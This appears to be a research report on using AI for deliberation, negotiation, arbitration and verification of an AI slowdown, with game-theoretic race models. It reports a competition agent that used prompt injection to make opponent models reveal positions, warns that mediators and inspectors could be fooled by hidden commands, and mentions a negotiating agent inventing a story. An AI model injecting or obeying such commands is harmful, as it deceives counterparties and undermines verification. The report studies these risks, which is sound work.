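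The test would miss other kinds of influence, though. Members can criticise what the machine wrote, but they may not notice an option it never offered. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) note in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* that the machine also infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. If the reward model misjudges people with unusual views, the drafts they would have liked may never reach the vote.

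The charity experiment shows that a facilitator can influence a result without anyone intending it. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one type of AI facilitator and 3.8 points less with another. Parisi and colleagues think this happened partly because the facilitators kept repeating the splits that participants had proposed, which made unusual proposals look more legitimate. This finding was exploratory, but it's worrying because participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI influenced the result.

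*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends limiting AI to finding agreement among positions that people wrote themselves. For instance, it could show a divided group that most members already support the same proposal. This would also create some of the common knowledge that two companies need before both will pause. Such a system would have less power over the wording, though it would still determine which positions people see first. It would lose the Habermas Machine's main strength, finding a compromise that nobody had thought of.

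Another approach is to accept that AI will change people's minds and test whether it does so in a good way. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* presents a benchmark that uses deliberative polls as the standard. An AI passes if it influences people's views in much the same way as balanced information and discussion with fellow citizens would.

### Volunteers and rivals

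The participants in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers, and the Habermas Machine's developers removed questions that might provoke offensive comments. Participants lost nothing by approving a statement. Rival AI companies or governments discussing a pause would have far more at stake, and some of them might lie.

Suppose three companies used the Habermas Machine to draft a pause agreement. One would accept a six-month pause but writes that it can't accept more than one month. The reward model relies only on the company's written opinion, so it would predict that the company will reject any longer pause. If the company then objects to the first draft, the revised draft may move further towards its stated position, because the machine tends to give dissenters extra weight after criticism. Rankings prevent participants from exaggerating how strongly they feel, but not from lying about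 which option they prefer. Tessler and colleagues say their method needs people who contribute in good faith.

Some evidence comes from a more serious conflict, where Konya and colleagues used AI in 2025 to look for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. But peacebuilders already want an agreement, so common ground is much easier to find among them than among the leaders who would have to sign one. The lack of any movement on Brexit also suggests that a short exercise has little effect once people have chosen sides.

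Agreement among citizens might put pressure on leaders. If a representative assembly endorsed a safety rule with support from both people who fear AI and people who don't, politicians would find it harder to claim that the public was too divided for them to act. But governments can ignore a rule that an AI mediator has helped citizens agree on. Ball reports in *Can science save democracy* that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik responded to three new studies of individual behaviour by calling for equal attention to political institutions, electoral rules and elites.

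## AI in negotiation and arbitration

Negotiators have more reason to mislead an AI mediator than the volunteers in the Habermas Machine study did, because a buyer who reveals his maximum price will probably end up paying it. An AI negotiation tool therefore has to find deals even when the parties gain by hiding what they would accept.

### Delegate, mediator and arbitrator

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an arrangement in which AI systems play three roles. For example, a baker who wants to rent a shop talks openly to an AI delegate that negotiates only for her. The delegate reads her accounts, asks how much she cares about parking and opening hours, and works out which terms would suit her. The landlord has a delegate too.

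Both delegates then deal with a neutral AI mediator. The mediator may learn that she would pay up to £2,400 a month and that he would accept £2,000, but it doesn't reveal either figure to the other side. It looks for and proposes terms that both would like, such as a lower rent for a longer lease. Each delegate takes the proposal back to its owner and explains how hard it would be to get better terms. A delegate interrupts its owner before then only if something important comes up and it can't tell what the owner would want.

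If the baker later complains that the landlord never fixed the roof, an AI arbitrator handles the dispute. Both sides confirmed the software's reading of the contract before they signed. The arbitrator collects invoices and messages, questions both sides, simulates a debate between reasonable views, and gives a decision with reasons. If a third party holds a deposit, the software can release it automatically. Either side can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, pay more for human auditors, and finally go to court. Cheap arbitration could help even when no dispute arises, because people turn down some deals that would cost too much to enforce.

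Forethought thinks current models can already do basic versions of these arbitration steps, but doubts their judgement in high-stakes cases. The models can't handle conflicting digital evidence about the physical world, such as two photographs that show the same roof dry and leaking. No one can yet verify that an AI arbitrator is neutral, either. Forethought suggests running one alongside a human arbitrator on the same cases, where only the human's decision counts.

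### How language models bargain

There is much more evidence on AI in negotiation than in arbitration. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee had a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes telling the company's Claude model what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained on the office messaging system and closed deals without human approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

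Most of the errors came from what the agents didn't know. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another invented a story about moving house while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog. People with a weaker model got worse prices, both in this trial and in the consumer markets of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025). The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so few had a reason to cheat.

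*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested models on a standard supply problem between companies, in which a buyer and a seller must agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knows how much demand to expect. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 of these negotiations against each other. They reached agreement in 98.9% and achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit. But they took about three rounds, when ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25 on average, and if delay is costly, the extra rounds wasted 21–34% of the possible profit.

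A high agreement rate can hide bad deals, since an agent that accepts anything always reaches agreement. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's test accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6% and the strongest never did. A simple program that checks each contract for a loss before anyone signs would catch these errors if it had the right figures for costs and sales.

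Negotiators may also try to manipulate the other side's AI. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and conducted about 120,000 negotiations over buying a chair, renting a home and taking a job. The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages so that the model reading them would obey. This made opponents reveal their bargaining positions, and the agent then pressed them with questions such as "how am I supposed to do that?"

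That agent didn't win overall, because the scoring also counted opponents' satisfaction, where it ranked in the bottom 4%. The best all-round agent prepared at length before each negotiation and had safeguards to stop opponents reading its plans. It reached a deal 81% of the time, one of the highest rates. But a party in a one-off negotiation over something important might not care how the other side feels afterwards. The person who wrote the manipulative prompt worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations, so similar methods may already be in use.

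Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people bargain with the agents in 1,550 negotiations. This part of the study was still running when they published, so it provides little evidence yet about who gets the better deal. People's ratings of the agents correlated moderately (0.54) with AI opponents' ratings.

Fixed rules can make agents more reliable. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 trials per condition with two models. When the agents chatted freely, they reached a deal in about 97% of trials with one model and 93% with the other. When they had to take turns and use set message types, such as "offer" and "accept", agents using either model always reached a deal. But when three agents had to divide goods fairly, only 4.2% of trials produced a usable result. The test's design may partly explain this failure, but it matters for AI risk because a slowdown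 in AI development would probably need more than two parties.

### Why no mediator can find every good deal

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that some good deals will fail however skilled the mediator is. Suppose the seller and the buyer of a painting each know only what it is worth to themselves, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Ideally they would trade whenever the buyer values the painting more, and the average gain would be 1/6, counting the cases without a trade as 0.

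A mediator could privately ask the buyer and seller of a painting what it is worth to them and, if the buyer's figure is higher, set a price halfway between the two. The buyer can lower the price by understating his value, and the seller can raise it by overstating hers, but each risks losing the deal by misstating too much. In the best stable outcome, the buyer states two-thirds of his value plus 1/12, and the seller states two-thirds of hers plus 1/4. If the painting is worth 0.8 to him and 0.6 to her, he says 0.62 and she says 0.65. The mediator then reports that no deal is possible, although any price between 0.6 and 0.8 would have left both better off.

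With these statements, a trade happens only if the buyer's true value is at least 1/4 above the seller's. A gap of size g occurs with probability density 1 − g, so the average gain is

∫ g(1 − g) dg, from g = 1/4 to g = 1, which equals 9/64.

This is 27/32 of the possible 1/6, or about 84%. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, compare it with fixing the price at 1/2 and letting each side accept or refuse, which captures 75% and gives neither side a reason to lie.

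No other procedure beats 84% in this case if the mediator has only the parties' word, either side can walk away, and no outsider adds money. More rounds of questions or a more intelligent mediator wouldn't help. The proof covers every system of questions and answers, because each is equivalent to one in which both sides state their true values and the rules apply the shading. The mediator could make honesty each side's best strategy and still complete every mutually beneficial trade by charging the buyer only the seller's figure and paying the seller the buyer's figure. In the example, it would collect 0.6 and pay out 0.8, and an outsider would have to supply the other 0.2.

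The loss depends on how the values are distributed. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best workable procedure always captures at least half of the possible gain, and that no higher guarantee holds in every case. The theorem assumes that both sides lie whenever lying benefits them, which AI delegates may not do. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in an auction where bidding one's true value is the best strategy. One model always bid its true value, and the other did so in only 3.3% of trials. Two delegates that always told the truth could complete every mutually beneficial trade, but an owner could often get a better price by switching to a delegate that bluffs.

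### Letting the mediator check the facts

The 84% limit disappears if the mediator can verify what each side tells it. It could then see that the painting is worth 0.8 to the buyer and 0.6 to the seller, and propose a price of 0.7. In practice a mediator can inspect bank balances, chip inventories and test results, but not how much somebody wants a painting, so verification helps most when a party's position depends on recorded facts.

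Parties will share their records only with a mediator that can't leak them. One proposal is to run an AI mediator in a trusted execution environment, hardware that runs code in isolation and can prove to outsiders which code it ran. The parties first agree on the code. The chip loads it, computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that only genuine chips hold. Each party checks the signed fingerprint, then sends encrypted records that only this code can read. The program gives its answer and deletes the rest, and even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to see the data it processes.

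Researchers have broken this protection more than once. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted signing keys from Intel chips. An attacker with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass for a secure one. In 2025 another team extracted keys from newer server chips by tapping the connection between processor and memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000. That attack requires physical access, which the computer's owner has. The parties also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a Chinese laboratory may not trust an American manufacturer.

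Even with perfect hardware, a fingerprint can show only that the mediator is the language model everyone approved, not that the model is fair. Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today. It suggests studying whether two parties could verify what is running on a computer in the room with them.

### A slowdown negotiated in secret

Suppose laboratory A wants its rival B to join a six-month slowdown. B would lose $600 million by slowing down, and the slowdown is worth $800 million to A, which could compensate B with computing power. Each sends its position to an AI mediator on secure hardware, which replies with proposed terms or "no deal" and deletes everything else. The advantage over ordinary talks is that a failed attempt reveals little about how far either side would have gone. But the plan could fail at each of these points:

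1. B may refuse to take part, since entering the talks hints that it might stop. A third laboratory, perhaps in another country, could also stay out and take the market from both.
2. Both may misstate their positions. If each knows only that the other's figure lies somewhere between 0 and $1 billion, this is the painting problem again. A offers $617 million, B asks for $650 million, and the slowdown fails.
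3. The records may be incomplete. The mediator can check the training logs that B submits, but not those of a data centre that B leaves out.
4. B may hide commands to the mediator in its documents, as the manipulative agent did in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition.
5. The answers themselves may leak secrets. If B can try again, it can ask for $700 million, then $800 million, then $900 million, and see where "deal" turns into "no deal". Allowing one attempt each would prevent this, but an honest party could then not correct a mistake.
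6. The mediator may favour certain terms. The strongest models belong to the laboratories that would be negotiating. When Liang and Xu let the same model play both sides, buyers got about 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's.
7. A regulator may treat the deal as collusion. Forethought warns that confidential tools could help AI companies act together against the public, and an outsider can't easily tell a secret safety agreement from a secret agreement on prices.
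8. Either side may sign and then cheat.

Engineers can reduce manipulation and leaks. Better software would do less to prevent refusals and misstatements, because these come from the laboratories' interests. A laboratory might refuse even if it wanted the deal, for fear of what the records would reveal.

### Secrets that open only for a committed partner

DiGiovanni and Clifton's research on conditional disclosure addresses that fear. They give the example of a country with a strong army and a weak point. Suppose the disputed territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10. The country wins a war 70% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, so a strong country won't accept less than 60 and a weak one will accept 20. If its opponent thinks the army is less than two-thirds likely to be strong, the opponent's best offer is 20. A strong country then fights, and on average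 it gets 60 and its opponent gets 20.

With conditional disclosure, the country reveals its secrets only once the opponent's software is committed to giving a strong country 70 and leaving the weak point alone. The two sides then get 70 and 30 without a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, add that a country wouldn't need conditional disclosure if it could prove its strength without exposing the weak point. Strong countries would prove their strength, and others could infer that any country that didn't was weak. A tool that certifies one fact at a time may therefore be enough for many negotiations, and it would be much easier to build.

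Programs that wait for each other to disclose first could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, using a shared random signal to decide when. If the probability is 1%, a cheat can expect to gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. To keep secrets safe during the check, they suggest that each side's AI put a copy of itself in a sealed digital box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what each side has committed to. If a copy tries to send out anything else that the other side has withheld, the box deletes its contents.

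DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge practical obstacles. Each side would need proof that the other runs the code it has shown. If a neural network makes the decisions, its commitments may be hard to find among its billions of parameters, and separately built systems may be unable to read each other's commitments.

### Commitments and threats

Software can also bind the parties to a deal. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other side's program is identical to its own and otherwise refuses. In the earlier dilemma, each company gets 4 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 5 if it races while its rival pauses. If both submit Tennenholtz's program, both pause. A company that switched to a program that races would get 1 instead of 4, because its rival's program would race too. A simpler commitment tool is a large deposit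 that software pays to the rival if a company breaks the pause, though somebody still has to detect the breach.

The same tools can make threats credible. Company A could submit a program that pauses only if B both pauses and pays A 2.5, and otherwise races. B would get 1.5 by agreeing and 1 by refusing, so it would pay. If both companies submit such programs, neither program's condition is met, and both race. Each company also has a reason to commit first, perhaps before it understands the situation.

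DiGiovanni and Clifton's main theorem allows for this outcome. They prove that any possible split can be stable if it gives each side at least what it could secure while the others punished it. These splits include efficient deals, but also very unequal ones. The theorem therefore shows that a good agreement can hold, but gives no reason to expect a fair agreement rather than extortion.

The operator of a commitment platform could refuse to enforce any penalty that leaves a party worse off than if nobody had negotiated. This would block a threat to sabotage a rival's data centre, but not company A's demand, because A threatens only to keep racing, which it would have done anyway. To prevent such demands, the companies would need to agree on what counts as a fair split, preferably before either commits to anything.

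## AI in verifying agreements

Software that commits a company to pause only while its rival pauses works only if someone can verify that the rival has paused. This means looking inside the rival's data centres, where an inspector may see valuable secrets. Some researchers hope that an AI inspector could read everything, report only a one-word verdict and keep no data.

### Why rivals refuse inspectors

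In the earlier dilemma, a company gets 4 if both companies pause and 5 if it races alone. Let d be the chance that inspections expose a cheat in time for its rival to resume racing, which cuts the cheat's payoff to 1. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − d) + d on average, or 5 − 4d, which is less than 4 once d passes 25%. Inspections can therefore miss most cheating and still make it worth less than pausing.

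The inspectors might also pick up research secrets that would be worth 2 to their own company if it raced alone. Its payoff from breaking the deal would then rise from 5 to 7, and it would prefer to keep its word only if the chance of being caught exceeded 50%. The other side would then need more intrusive inspections in return, which may give away more secrets.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off between transparency and security explains why states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspections must reveal enough to make cheating likely to be detected, but not so much that they give the inspecting side a military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. They point out that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could prove its compliance by opening its territory.

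After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had no weapons programme to hide but expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

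Large data centres are about as easy to see as warships, which makes agreements on AI easier to verify. But secrets are harder to protect during inspections, because a valuable training method might fit on a few pages, which an inspector could memorise.

### How a sealed inspector would work

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, agree to train no model above a certain size for six months. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a way for B to check A's records without reading them. Applied to this case, it would work roughly as follows:

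1. A declares what its data centre is doing.
2. Devices on the cables compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. A keeps the data and B gets only the fingerprints.
3. B later picks some fingerprints at random, and A loads the matching data into a sealed machine. A can't substitute other data, because the fingerprints wouldn't match.
4. The machine repeats the computation and compares the result with A's records and declaration.
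5. The machine gives an answer in a format agreed in advance, such as "compliant" or "not compliant", and erases the data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting such devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world.

Much of this verification needs no AI inspector. But repeating a computation shows only that a program produced the recorded output, and someone still has to decide whether the agreement allows that program. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo warns that a company could disguise the training of a dangerous system as harmless alignment research, and that only an expert would recognise the disguise. A human expert would remember any secrets in the code, but the two sides could erase an AI model's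 memory after it had read the same code.

Forethought describes a broader version, in which an AI auditor reviews all of A's data, asks for anything that seems to be missing and answers questions agreed in advance. The auditor also reports how adequate its access was. This is useful because an auditor that could answer only "compliant" or "not compliant" would have to guess if it had seen only half the records. Forethought thinks this tool is harder to build than most of its other proposals because it would need to be very reliable. Forethought suggests starting with a system that tries to distinguish a real company's records and software from counterfeits.

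Each laboratory would have to trust several things:

- A has to trust that nothing except the answer can leave the sealed machine, and that the machine really erases the data. It also has to trust that B can't piece together its secrets from repeated answers, as it could in a secret negotiation.
- B has to trust that the devices cover every cable, and that A has no undeclared data centre. It also has to trust that A hasn't fooled the inspector, for instance by hiding commands in its files as the manipulative negotiating agent did.
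- Both have to trust that the model doesn't favour the company or country that made it, and that somebody fair will settle disputes over its answers.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* claims that the only parts both sides need to trust are simple analogue ones that both can inspect. Each side could use its own small devices, with B's comparing the fingerprints and A's controlling what leaves the room. This would avoid relying on trusted execution environments, which researchers have broken. The design doesn't settle whose AI model judges the code. The laboratories could run one model from each side and investigate whenever the answers differed, although two models with similar training might miss the same trick.

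### Which checks exist today

Agreements on AI would probably focus on computing power. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that large-scale development needs big clusters of chips, which outsiders can detect and count, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Researchers propose several layers of checks, so that one may catch cheating that another misses.

| Layer | What it would show | Possible use of AI | State in 2026 |
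|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Where the large sites are | Searching satellite images | Analysts track sites by satellite, but no treaty requires declarations |
| Chip counts | How many chips each side has | Matching sales records | Records exist, but smuggled chips are hard to trace |
| Network monitoring | What enters and leaves a site | None needed for fingerprints | Ordinary devices exist, and engineers are developing secure ones |
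| Power monitoring | Whether electricity use fits the declared work | Recognising patterns | Under development |
| Workload checks | Whether the work matches the declaration | Judging unfamiliar code | Small pilot |
| Whistleblowers | What the machines miss | None | Legal protection varies |

FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check, because permits and company announcements aren't enough on their own. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, the signed proofs that secure chips already produce can also show that a chip is genuine and has the latest security updates.

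Workload checks are much less mature. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes the company's pilot, which combines network monitoring with repeated computations on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A rack holds dozens of chips, while the largest data centres have hundreds of thousands. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that monitoring traffic inside a data centre would add 0.2–1.5% to its cost. The connections there are so fast that the monitoring devices would probably have to sample the traffic instead of recording all of it.

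*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking rules on AI in data centres looks possible within a few years, given serious effort. This would require new hardware and a separate data centre that both sides had verified and could use for private computations. According to the report, the prospects are worse for verifying detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because of political obstacles. A limit on training would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on what a drone may do.

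### How Plan A would verify a slowdown

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the most detailed public scenario of a verified slowdown. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The team presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the verification scheme described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which few companies design and few factories make. They would trace existing chips through customer records, then move them all to licensed data centres that both sides could inspect and monitor. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, isn't a neutral judge, because he contributed some writing to the plan and has recommended grants for groups building the verification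 technology.

Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress sits in large data centres, which governments could declare. Alexander reports that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo estimates that the verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10–100 million for a $10 billion site.

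The team also worked out what a cheater could do with the remaining 1% or so. In one branch of the scenario, the Chinese government hides a project beneath a hydroelectric power station and supplies it with smuggled chips. Kokotajlo concludes that the project would be too slow to pose much of a threat within a couple of years, but could over decades. He adds that if such a small project could reach superintelligence in two years, the big projects could do it in months, which would make the current race even more dangerous.

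That is a good reason to prefer a deal to a race, but the deal could still be unsafe. The big projects would have agreed to slow down, while the hidden project would go as fast as it could and might learn from what they published.

Plan A would publish the activity of research data centres in real time while keeping customers' data private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly audits, since a company could do a month of forbidden work between visits. Publishing this activity also weakens the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because an inspector can't steal what is already public, but it does so by giving rivals the secrets. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the terms most attractive to China, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse.

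Friedman also disputes the claim that the scheme is "trustless", since the two countries would still have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He says that, by the plan's own assessment, core work on inspections and on preventing leaks has not started or is behind schedule, yet the scenario reaches near-total accounting of chips in about three years. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years.

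*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In the scenario, when the two governments disagree about a risky training method, their presidents threaten each other until they reach a bargain. The critic also fears that governments could use the monitoring equipment to read almost everything people do with AI. One of the plan's creators replied that openness would still be better than the status quo, and that the plan could work with much more private use of AI.

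### The arithmetic of detection

If ten independent checks each have a 20% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). This is the main argument for using several layers of verification. But if every check examines the same declared site and the violation happens elsewhere, all ten will miss it. Satellite images, sales records and whistleblowers are more likely to be independent of one another than ten AI models reading the same logs.

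Random sampling works well against large violations. If the sealed machine examines one record in every thousand and recognises any forbidden one it sees, a party with n forbidden records goes undetected with probability 0.999ⁿ. This probability is about 90% for 100 records, 37% for 1,000 and less than 1% for 5,000.

Checks can also flag honest behaviour as cheating. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves this problem out, because its inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never report cheating that did not happen. Suppose inspectors run 1,000 checks with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and five of those checks look at real cheating, each with a 20% chance of catching it. On average there will be one true alarm and about ten false ones, so an accused country would probably be innocent.

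Requiring a second alarm before acting prevents most false accusations while still catching most cheats. With ten independent checks, acting on any single alarm catches 89% of cheats but accuses 10% of honest parties, while acting only on two or more catches 62% and accuses 0.4%. In the example of the two companies, a 62% chance of being caught is still enough to deter cheating, even if inspections leak secrets. AI could make the extra checks cheap enough to run routinely.

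The harm done by a mistake depends on the punishment. Under Plan A, each country could disable the other's newest data centres if the deal collapsed, for instance by withholding codes that the chips regularly need to keep working. Kokotajlo sees this as a last resort after complaints and threats. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can show whether a country has launched nuclear missiles, whereas the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be conflicting expert opinions.

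### Hardware, access and consent

AI could ease the trade-off between transparency and security, which might make some new agreements possible. Coe and Vaynman found that the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where they thought this trade-off was mild. But AI can't read the records of an undeclared data centre or install monitoring devices in a country that refuses them.

Even a government willing to keep an agreement might be unable to prove that it is doing so. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling could leave Beijing unsure where some of China's chips are, and so unable to account for them to Washington. He would have the US either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them, neither of which depends on better AI.

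Consent may be the largest obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one. Friedman adds that monitoring can show whether a state has broken its promise, but can't give it a reason to keep that promise as the balance of power changes. He reports that the AI Futures Project itself gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. According to 80,000 Hours, the project's members put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%.

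Still, some governments may refuse to negotiate because they believe a rival could cheat without being caught, and working verification tools would remove that reason. Political willingness can also change faster than engineers can build hardware. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games, in which players take the roles of governments and companies. In quite a few, the United States and China agreed to a drastic shutdown of AI, but usually only after an AI had escaped human control.

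## Whether better knowledge of rivals speeds up a race

An inspector who checks whether a rival has paused may also learn how advanced the rival's AI is, and forecasting tools could estimate this from public evidence. That knowledge could make a race more dangerous, because a company that finds it is two months behind may skip safety tests to catch up. But a company that finds it is three years behind may give up, which would give the leader time to be careful.

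More accurate forecasts can speed up a race or slow it down, depending on whether they concern who is ahead, how dangerous the technology is, or whether the rival would honour a pause.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

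A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability matters more than skipping precautions, because dropping all of them adds only 1 to a team's score.

The table gives the winner's safety when there are two teams. Where a formula gives more than 1, the winner is completely safe.

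| What each team knows | Winner's safety |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ / 2e |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (1 + e) |
| Both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ / e |

With n teams, 2e becomes ne, 1 + e becomes 1 + (n − 1)e, and Δ is the best team's lead over the second best.

The third formula comes from the point at which the weaker team would try to overtake. If the leader chooses safety s, the weaker team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose a higher s, the weaker team would overtake it.

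Suppose e is 1 and the stronger team has a capability of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Now suppose both capabilities become public:

- In a near tie, with the weaker team at 0.9, the lead is 0.1. The leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.
- With a large lead, and the weaker team at 0.2, the lead is 0.8. The leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

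In this two-team race, revealing the gap makes the outcome safer if the lead is more than e/(1 + e) of the leader's capability. That threshold is half if e is 1 and a third if e is 0.5.

Averaged over all the capabilities that the two teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both |
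|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing, because a team that can't tell whether it is close to winning gains little by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now know far more about their own models, so the last two columns apply, and in those columns whether better knowledge of rivals speeds up the race depends on the numbers.

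### When the leader can still lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead brings victory. A competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

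In one simulation, a parameter m sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. With high enmity, public knowledge of both capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Rivals who know they are tied will cut corners if a little extra speed is likely to decide the race, but if luck matters more, the extra speed isn't worth the risk.

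Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published their work on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing the gap between rivals will become more dangerous as the race nears its end.

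Other assumptions matter too. Armstrong and colleagues treat a large lead as safe, but *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that can deploy a technology before making it safe, finds this only when rivals aren't very hostile. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it finds that a larger gap between bitter enemies means more risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also show that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's.

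Rivals could also share their discoveries, which is different from revealing how far ahead they are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies racing through the last stage before AI surpasses top human experts. In the model, this stage takes 18 months if they race and 69 under a rule that limits everyone's research. If every company published its discoveries immediately, they would slow to the same pace without a rule, because nobody could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work secret, and the figures depend on assumptions from the AI Futures Project's scenario.

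A leader could share some discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* finds that when the rewards for being first are high, such a deal works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. An accurate estimate of the gap could help the two sides see whether a deal is possible.

### The missile gap and other races

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Fear of this "missile gap" drove a rapid American build-up. In 1961, with the help of photographs from its first spy satellites, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40.

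Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by proving how many missiles it had. But the United States kept building after it corrected its estimate of the Soviet force in 1961, and it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. This was mainly a race to build more of a known weapon, so it tells us less about how safely states develop a new one.

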